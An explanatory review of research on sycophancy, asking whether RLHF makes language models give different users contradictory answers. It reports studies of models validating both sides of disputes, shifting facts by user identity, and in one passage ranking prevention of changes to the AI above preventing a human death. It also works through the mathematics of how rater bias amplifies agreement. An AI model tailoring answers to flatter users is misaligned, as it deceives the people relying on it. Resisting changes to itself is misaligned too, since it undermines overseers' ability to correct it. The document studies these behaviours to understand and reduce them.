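# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make a language model's views less consistent across conversations?

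## What would it mean for a model to hold the same view in every conversation?

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a piece of writing with plausible words. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through several more rounds of training. One of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the model towards replies that people prefer. Since the early 2020s, researchers have suspected that RLHF also teaches a model to agree with the person asking. If so, the same model will give different people different answers to the same question, and someone who reads only one of the conversations will not notice.

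Controlled trials have generally found that sugar does not make children hyperactive. Suppose a father tells a chat assistant that sugar obviously has this effect on his children and asks whether it does so in general. A teacher tells the same assistant that she thinks the idea is a myth and asks the same question. The assistant agrees with both of them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a typical case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. They point out that each exchange can look fine alone and that the fault appears only when someone compares several. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, likewise argue that some failures of models to behave as intended are better understood as problems of consistency than as failures to find the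 best response.

### Coherence, accuracy and adaptation

Cross-context coherence means giving compatible answers to the same question regardless of the user's stated view, the framing or the conversation. The wording can differ. An assistant could tell the father about parents' expectations and the teacher about the trials, as long as both get the same answer on sugar. Pres and colleagues express this requirement as a function φ of two prompts and their replies. When the prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, φ is 0 if the replies mean the same and −1 if they do not. A coherent model has an average φ close to 0.

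Tailoring is the opposite: changing the substance of an answer, and not only its tone or level, to fit the user's view or framing.

A reply can be internally consistent and still be tailored to the user's opinion. The model's reply to the father, for example, might argue without contradiction from blood glucose to energy to restlessness. Sending the model his message ten times and counting how often the answers agree does little to reveal tailoring, since all ten replies respond to the same stated opinion. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) note a related weakness in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, which is that repeated sampling can keep producing the same incorrect answer.

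Coherence is also different from accuracy. A model that tells everybody that sugar causes hyperactivity is coherent but wrong. The two are still connected, because a model that answers yes to one user and no to another must be wrong at least once. Wu and colleagues tested the connection by placing irrelevant sentences on the same broad topic before a question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to a palace, and measuring how far the answers shifted. They computed this stability score without using correctness, yet more stable answers were more often correct. On a set of arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On high-school statistics the figure was only about 60%, so stability is sometimes weak evidence of truth. The added sentences also contained no user opinions, so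 a model could pass this test and still agree with both the father and the teacher.

Some differences between conversations are welcome. OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing. The assistant may acknowledge a user's stance or sympathise with it, but should not change its own position solely to agree. A paediatrician and a ten-year-old can therefore receive very different explanations of the sugar trials. If the father adds that his son has diabetes, the advice about sweets should change too, because he has added a relevant fact.

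It is harder to tell whether the substance of an answer has changed when a model selects different true facts for different people. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) examined answers to users from different demographic groups and found changes in both the level of explanation and the selection of facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained border documents to minors by comparing them to a library card, which is a change of level. Asked whether the border between the United States and Mexico is secure, Qwen-3-Max opened with facts about enforcement for one group of users (average age 39) and facts about geography for another (average age 21). All of these facts may be true. But a reader who sees only enforcement figures may well reach a different conclusion from one who sees only the length of the border, and in that case the selection has changed the substance.

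Evidence from the user is another legitimate reason to answer differently. If the father pastes in a large, careful trial that found an effect, the model should give it weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges such a change by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or reach a right one by accepting an unsupported claim. A more forceful tone does not count as support. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) distinguishes a rational response to new evidence or a compelling argument from a response to a user's mere expression of certainty.

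Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a user's belief provides some weak evidence, even without supporting reasons. Ignoring the user's view completely is therefore not obviously ideal for every question, especially questions about the user's own life. On the general question about sugar, one father's impression adds almost nothing to the published trials, so it should barely change the model's answer.

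### Deference, capitulation and the two-user gap

Deference is shifting an answer towards a view stated in the prompt, such as the opinion the father gives with his question. Capitulation is dropping an answer already given when the user objects without new evidence. If the father had asked a neutral question, received a "no", and replied that he did not think that was right, a model that then switched to "yes" would have capitulated. Capitulation happens within one conversation, but it also makes the model incoherent between conversations, because a user who objects leaves with a different answer from one who does not. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two behaviours separately because they may have different origins in training.

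The simplest number for the effect of a stated view is the two-user gap:

two-user gap = P(model asserts the claim | user believes it) − P(model asserts the claim | user denies it)

Here the claim is that sugar makes children hyperactive. Suppose a researcher sends the father's and the teacher's messages to a model 100 times each, and the model asserts the claim in 40 replies to the father and 10 replies to the teacher. The gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A gap of 0 means the user's stated view doesn't affect how often the model asserts the claim, and a gap of 1 means the model's answer matches the user's view every time. A negative gap means the model tends to contradict the user.

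The gap measures how much the answer depends on the user's view and leaves out ordinary randomness, so it suits a study of agreement but misses some kinds of incoherence. If each reply either asserts or denies the claim, the father and the teacher receive opposite answers with probability 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42, and the average of φ is −0.42. A model that asserts the claim at random half the time, whoever the user is, has a two-user gap of 0, yet any two users receive opposite answers half the time.

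Bhalla and Gligorić use a similar measure. They nudge a model towards a position and then away from it, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that it adopts the position in each case. The sugar example scores log(0.40/0.10), or about 0.60. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 would give the same score, but the two-user gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03, so the ratio is far more sensitive to rare assertions. Both measures can be used on moral and political questions because neither requires knowing the correct answer.

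Many studies report a cruder measure, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes. Yao and colleagues explain that this share depends on both the influence of the user's view and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Suppose the sugar model asserts the claim 20 times in 100 when nobody offers an opinion. "No" then leads by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, in log-odds. When the father gives his opinion, the model asserts the claim 40 times in 100, and the lead falls to ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. The model is now twice as likely to say "yes", but a test that records only the most likely answer would show no change, because that answer is still "no".

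### Causes other than sycophancy

Models' answers also change when the prompt contains no opinion to agree with. A framing effect occurs when describing the same choice in different words leads to a different decision. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models choosing between a safe option and a gamble chose the safe option more often when the wording described lives saved than when it described lives lost. Giving the models extra information narrowed the difference in most of them, but two kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points. All six answered without reasoning first, and the paper cites other work in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to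 68.8%.

Framing and sycophancy overlap when the wording hints at what the user thinks, as in "Why does sugar make children hyperactive?" *FramingQA* (2026) used questions of this sort in law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that high accuracy on each wording did not guarantee the same answer across wordings. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of two wordings can still give different answers to 20% of the questions, if it gets different questions wrong under each wording.

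A model's answers can also depend on who the user appears to be. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models were more likely to shift factual answers towards a conservative outlook for older users and a liberal one for younger users. Those shifts could be attempts to please the user, but the same study found that models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants, which is hard to explain that way. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that identity cues changed a Llama model's answers while its internal knowledge stayed stable, so a different answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model's beliefs have changed.

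A model's answers can also depend on the language of a conversation and on what was discussed earlier in it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same Swiss ballot questions to models in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only 50.0%. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Some of that shift may be a reasonable response to arguments, but the 54.7% figure does not distinguish that part from the rest.

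Finding that a model is incoherent therefore does not by itself show that human feedback contributed. To show that, a study has to hold the language, persona and wording fixed, vary only the user's stated view, and make the comparison both before and after the relevant stage of training.

### What each stage of training rewards

The stages are well documented for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the training data along with checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at particular points in its training.

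Pretraining, the first stage, raises the probability that a model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one concentrating on mathematics, code and general knowledge and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which has not yet had any assistant training. Its training rewarded good prediction of text, whether or not the writer was right about sugar. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage, so its base model is not a perfectly clean starting point for studying later stages.

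Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example replies, so whether it learns to politely correct mistaken parents or to humour them depends on the examples.

In preference training, a person, or another model acting as judge, picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, a separate program that scores replies, to these choices and then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies. Both methods train the model towards whatever the judges favoured. A judge who shares the father's opinion may prefer the reply that confirms it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out formally when such preferences produce a reward for agreement.

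Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an outcome-verified reward, which is based on an automatic check of the result, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a test for a piece of code. If someone turned the sugar question into a quiz item with "no" as the recorded answer, "no" would earn the reward with either the father's message or the teacher's. Most real conversations have no answer key. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and the last stage also included prompts that no program could fully check. They made another version, RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model, so researchers can study its effects without SFT and DPO.

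All of these stages score one conversation at a time. Pres and colleagues observe that SFT maximises the probability of each example reply given its own prompt, while RLHF and RLVR maximise the expected reward of each reply given its own prompt. No term in either objective compares what the father heard with what the teacher heard. Training can still produce coherent views if the rewards happen to favour the same answer in both conversations. Whether to expect this depends on whether the rewards come from human preferences or from checked outcomes.

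Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) helped establish the hypothesis that people tend to prefer replies that match a user's views, so training on their preferences makes a model give different users different answers. The opposing hypothesis is that a reward for checked outcomes favours the same answer whoever asks, so training on it makes a model's answers more similar across users.

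## How much do today's models change their answers with the user?

Information about the user seems to change released chat models' factual answers only slightly, but their advice and moral verdicts much more. This pattern is rough because the studies behind it use different scales. They also mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

### Facts

For *ConsistencyAI*, researchers at Duke University and the University of North Carolina asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs, gun control and the safety of covid vaccines. They made each request 100 times per model, each time describing the user as a different imaginary American. The descriptions gave age, sex, education, occupation and similar details, so a model would have had to infer the user's politics to tailor its answers to them.

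A separate program then turned each reply into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. The researchers compared the replies in pairs by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The 25 models averaged 0.8555, with Grok-4 highest at 0.9137 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 0.6719. Reasoning ability alone did not predict a model's score. Among topics, housing costs had the lowest average (0.8208). The US trade deficit, on which the government publishes standard monthly figures, had the highest (0.9245). Political controversy did not reliably predict a topic's score, since crime rates among illegal immigrants had the second-highest average.

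The average of 0.8555 measures how similar the replies' embeddings are, not the share of facts that two users both received. "Sugar makes children hyperactive" and "sugar does not make children hyperactive" contradict each other, but an embedding can place them close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words. Two replies that reach the same conclusion through different examples can score lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5's library-card comparison was enough to set its replies to minors apart. Qwen-3-Max scored above average, at 0.8785, despite its two different openings on border security. Failed replies also affect the scores. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score of any model on any topic, 0.4880 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where several of its replies were empty or invalid.

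The score also mixes the effect of the user with ordinary randomness. To separate the two, the researchers had every model answer one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times for a single imaginary user. In 20 of the 25 models, replies were less similar across users than for the single user. If the user made no difference and each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 20 or more would show this pattern about once in 500 tries. The researchers also measured how much the replies overlapped in the names they mentioned, such as agencies and scientific bodies. Only 14 models were less consistent across users on that measure, and chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in three. The user's identity therefore seems to affect emphasis more than which organisations a model cites. The control covered only one topic and one user, so it doesn't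 show how large the effect is on the other 14 topics.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The models changed answers when a user challenged them, but information about the user's background and personality did not systematically make this worse.

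### Advice and debate

Users reveal information about themselves over many conversations, and many assistants now store it. Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 students in the United States for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries over about two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation and made 90 queries on average.

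The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with and without each student's history. They adapted the requests from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, the forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic only if the reply did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators about 81.5% of the time.

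A history was either the full conversations or a memory profile, a summary of the user based on those conversations. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
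| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The changes are linear regression estimates, in percentage points. Strictly, they apply to a user who is neither a man nor a liberal, but the adjustments for other users were not statistically significant. Llama's figure for full conversations is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' histories that made it produce gibberish.

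Two people who behaved the same way can therefore get different verdicts if the assistant has a profile of only one of them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the profile would raise the share of replies that find no fault from about three in ten to three in four. The father's and the teacher's opinions pull the model in opposite directions, whereas the added history tended to push models towards telling the user that they had done nothing wrong.

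Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues used a history of unrelated, machine-generated conversations, the rate still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Zewe's MIT News article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a memory profile condenses the conversations and still had a larger effect in three of the models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have contributed.

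Kelley and Riedl's results fit that suggestion. They gave nine models 250 disputes from the same Reddit forum, with and without an invented description of the user, but didn't tell the models how to use the description. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two replies to each dispute. If the description made no difference, GPT-4o-mini should have favoured the personalised reply about half the time. It rated that reply more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 68.3%. On how the replies assigned responsibility, the figure was 50.3%, and no model differed significantly from half. So the description softened the tone without changing the verdict. The two studies also used mostly different models and different scoring, so the missing instruction is only one possible reason for the different results.

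When users asked open questions for advice, the description of the user even made models more willing to question how the user saw the problem. The judge rated the personalised reply as more accepting of the user's view in only 26.8% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl think that a model acting as an adviser uses details about the user to make a diagnosis.

In debates, by contrast, a description of the user made the reply more open to the user's opinion in 72.6% of comparisons. Each debate began with an argument for an assigned position, and a simulated user then strongly disagreed. Kelley and Riedl tested whether any extra text would have the same effect, using one model, Qwen3 235B. The figure was 50.0% with neutral text and 83.5% with demographic details alone.

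They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. Telling the defender about its opponent did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position, but it did so significantly more often when the opponent included invented personal experiences in its rebuttals. It is unclear whether this was capitulation, because personal experience can be a kind of evidence and the researchers had chosen the position the defender argued for.

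### Political explanations

Jain and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini describe the world as the user sees it, which is different from agreeing that the user behaved well. They asked the models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, taxes and immigration. Students saw one explanation written with their conversations as context and one written without, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own politics.

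Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini), but it did when the model had worked out the student's politics. The researchers had each model guess the student's views and asked the student to grade the guess. When Claude's guess was very accurate, its explanations were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views than when it made no guess. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was 0.24 points. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%.

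This is closer to tailoring in the sense of the father and the teacher, since a conservative and a liberal would hear about different policies or hear the same policy described differently. But the effect is modest, and the request lets the model choose the policy. Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but some of those differences might have appeared even if the model had answered twice without any history. Jain and colleagues did not have students rate two answers produced that way, so there is no baseline for the 48%.

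### Moral conflicts told from each side

A more direct test gives a model both sides of one dispute. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected posts from the same Reddit forum where readers had judged that the poster was not in the wrong and somebody else was clearly at fault. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after her mother insulted her. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to insult her daughter.

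The researchers put 1,591 such pairs to 11 models between March and September 2025 and allowed only two answers, at fault or not at fault. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often, at 15% each, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. The seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranged from 49% for Mistral 7B to 68% for Llama 3 8B. Within the Llama and Mistral families, larger models did not consistently clear both narrators less often.

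The result translates almost directly into the two-user gap. Take the claim that the daughter was in the right. The model asserts it by clearing the daughter when she asks, or by blaming the mother when the mother asks. If the model clears the daughter with probability a and the mother with probability b, then

two-user gap = a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

The average gap across all the disputes equals the share of pairs in which the model clears both people minus the share in which it blames both. If the model clears both in 48% of pairs, the average gap is therefore at most 0.48. A model that ignored the story and cleared every narrator with probability 0.7 would clear both in 49% of pairs and blame both in 9%, for a gap of 0.40.

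As that example suggests, a model might have a high rate for reasons other than flattery. It might tend to answer "not at fault" in general, or accept whichever one-sided account it receives. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that nobody in them was speaking to the model. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35% and Llama 3 8B's from 68% to 64%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. If these models cleared both sides mainly to flatter the user, we would expect a bigger drop. However, on some other prompts two of the models still addressed the subject of a third-person story as "you", so the rewriting may not have fully removed the user.

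The rewritten stories also raise doubts. The test works if the wrongdoer asks about their own conduct, as the mother does. But the paper's appendix includes an instruction for GPT-4o to write questions about whether the other person was at fault. In a story written that way, the answer "not at fault" would no longer clear the narrator. The two accounts may also include different facts, which could make some difference in the verdict reasonable.

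When the models could answer freely, they emotionally validated both sides in 60% of pairs and accepted both sides' framing of the dispute in 76%. Validating both people isn't necessarily incoherent, but accepting both framings is more worrying because the mother and daughter disagree about what the problem is.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it claimed to have minimised sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' results support this only in part. GPT-5 told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong less often than most models did, but it was the most likely of the 11 models to accept questionable assumptions in a separate set of statements from people seeking advice.

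### Values across settings

Values are harder to test, because there is often no agreed answer and the user may not have stated a view. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), varied the task instead of the user. They had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

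In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The researchers tested every pair of settings for each model and trait, and the model's choices differed significantly in 37% of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most often (33 of 60 tests) and Llama 3.1 8B least often (15 of 60). For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting had a significant effect in 22 of 60 tests and paraphrasing the question did in 3 of 30, so the setting seems to matter more than the exact wording.

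The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The overall order barely changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). Choices between outcomes ranked close together were less stable. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to the AI ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

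Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model treats as worth one unit of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the typical change because it compares only the two extremes. The average difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

A further result is easy to misread. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the same five settings, and the researchers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. For each trait they ranked the nine models within each setting, and then measured how well the five rankings agreed using Kendall's W:

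W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings (5), n is the number of models (9), and S measures how widely the models' total ranks spread around their average. W is 1 if all the settings rank the models identically and 0 if there is no agreement. The average W was 0.66, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.58 between two settings.

W measures how consistently the models rank against each other, so this result does not mean that a model keeps 66% of its values when the setting changes. If all nine models became much angrier in Reddit posts but stayed in the same order, W would still be 1. W would be low if nearly identical models swapped places, which is relevant here because the models' scores typically differed by only about 0.3 percentage points.

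These shifts are failures of cross-context coherence if each answer gives the model's own view, but they may not be sycophancy. A video script is written in the voice of the person who will deliver it, so the model may be predicting what that person would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. They cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic found that the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow set of questions about AI welfare.

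### Differences between models and their causes

These rankings don't establish why some models change their answers more than others. A memory profile made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini more agreeable but had no significant effect on the company's newer GPT-5.1. Better preference data could explain the difference, but so could changes in the pretraining text, the example replies, the use of verified rewards or the model's size.

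Comparing released models does not show which stage of training caused their similarities or differences. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the setting comes from pretraining, because they found it in five models from three countries and with different internal designs. But all five had also gone through assistant training, so the later stages could be responsible too.

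## Why would a reward learned from human preferences favour a different answer for each user?

RLHF could make a model's answers depend on the user if raters prefer replies that agree with the user. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices would then learn to score agreement highly, and training the language model to raise that score would make agreement more common. The father and the teacher would get different answers about sugar, even if no developer wanted that. The mathematics linking these steps is fairly solid, but it is less clear whether raters favour agreement, and by how much.

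### What raters prefer

The best-known evidence comes from the 2023 study by Anthropic, led by Mrinank Sharma. The models it tested, such as Claude 2, are long out of date, but part of its evidence concerns people's choices. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which people picked the better of two replies. For each pair, GPT-4 recorded which reply had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. The researchers then predicted the human choices from these features with a logistic regression:

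P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the raters favoured that feature with everything else equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

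Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

Some of this effect may be harmless. GPT-4 was asked which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which covers more than opinions about facts. If a user says she is a vegetarian, a reply with vegetarian recipes matches her preferences and is a better reply.

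In a second experiment, Anthropic's researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how probable Claude 2 rated each one. "Sugar makes kids hyperactive" was in the sixth level. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored several possible replies. A sycophantic reply that argued convincingly for the misconception scored higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time.

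The 95% figure exaggerates the preference for agreement because the sycophantic replies, each chosen by the researchers as the best of 4,096 attempts, were also much better written. The 45% figure is a fairer comparison, but the hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so its preference model may have favoured some of them because it failed to identify them as false. A preference model that mistakenly treats the sugar claim as true would reward "yes" for both the teacher and the father, which would make the language model wrong without making it inconsistent.

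Cheng and colleagues looked for subtler kinds of agreement when they developed *ELEPHANT*. They compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and did the same for 10,000 random pairs from hh-rlhf.

| Share of replies that… | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | hh-rlhf, preferred | hh-rlhf, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validate the user's emotions | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
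| avoid clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but those in framing were not. Framing matters most for coherence, since a model can't accept both the father's and the teacher's premises without contradicting itself. So these datasets reward a warm and cautious tone more clearly than they reward tailoring. A cautious tone could still contribute to tailoring if a model learns to leave out sentences that would contradict the user.

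### How a reward model learns the preference

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts choices between pairs into scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two replies, and r is the reward. Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives the log-odds of winning, ln(P / (1 − P)). A reply that wins half of its comparisons against another has the same reward. One that wins 56% has a reward 0.24 higher, and one that wins 73% has a reward about 1 higher.

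In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out when the learned reward favours agreement. Take the father's message and all the replies that a model might give to it. Pair each reply that agrees with him with each reply that corrects him, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one:

B(x) = average of ln[P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correcting reply wins)]

B(x) is their measure of labeller bias. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average for correcting ones equals B(x). Agreeing replies therefore have a higher average reward exactly when B(x) is positive. The reward model can favour agreement just by reproducing the raters' choices accurately.

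Real choices may not fit the model exactly. Suppose that, for these pairs, the raters' probabilities and the fitted ones all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and that the two differ by ε on average. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward still favours agreement if B(x) is greater than ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, this threshold is 0.22. In the worst case, a reward model that is off by two percentage points on average could therefore cancel most of a bias of 0.24, which corresponds to a 56% win rate.

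The learned reward can favour correction even when agreeing replies win most of their comparisons, because a few replies that raters strongly dislike can outweigh many that they slightly prefer. For example, if nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other one in ten is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction.

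For coherence, the most important property of B(x) is that it depends on the prompt. It measures a preference for whichever view the user expressed. Shapira and colleagues point out that it can be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same topic. Collecting equal numbers of messages from parents like the father and sceptics like the teacher would not cancel the bias, because the reward model could learn from both groups to reward agreement.

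Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer reward models, including one that led a public ranking, and found that sycophancy persisted. Using a model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove it either. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model compare replies according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. When they fitted a reward to Gemma's choices, using a list of named features, sycophancy still had a positive weight. Shapira and colleagues suggest supervision by written rules or by other models to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but this result shows that written rules are not always enough.

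### How training amplifies the preference

Once the reward exists, developers train the language model to earn more of it. They also usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, which in most cases is the model after SFT. Writing π₀ for this starting model and π for the trained one, training maximises, for each prompt:

average reward of π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the penalty holds the model back. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

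π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), so replies with a high reward become more common at the expense of the rest. Real training methods only approximate this.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with the father 20% of the time, agreeing replies all have a reward one unit higher than correcting ones, and β is 1. Agreement gets a weight of 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54, and correction keeps a weight of 0.80. The trained model then agrees with him in 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.80), or 40%, of its replies.

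Shapira and colleagues turn this into a general result. Let g be 1 when a reply agrees with the user and 0 when it does not. The trained model's average of g is the starting model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in P(agree) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own replies. It is positive if agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards, and in that case training makes agreement more common. When every reply either agrees or does not, the formula becomes

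change in P(agree) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and non-agreeing replies. In the father's case this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34 = 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Labeller bias affects behaviour through B(x), which determines the sign of that difference.

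Strong optimisation can make a type of reply less common even if its average reward is higher. Suppose that agreeing replies always have a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1%, the brilliant ones, have a reward of 10. Agreement has the higher average reward, and weak optimisation (β = 0.1) makes it more common. Stronger optimisation (β = 0.5) makes it less common, because the rare brilliant corrections then have much more influence. Similarly, if a few extremely persuasive sycophantic replies have very high rewards, training can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward.

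### Why certainty protects a model

The factor p(1 − p) in the formula is largest, at 0.25, when the starting model is equally likely to agree or disagree. It falls to 0.0475 when one answer has a 95% probability and to about 0.01 at 99%. This kind of training makes replies the model already gives more likely, so if the model almost never agrees with the father, there is almost no agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident regardless of the user's stance.

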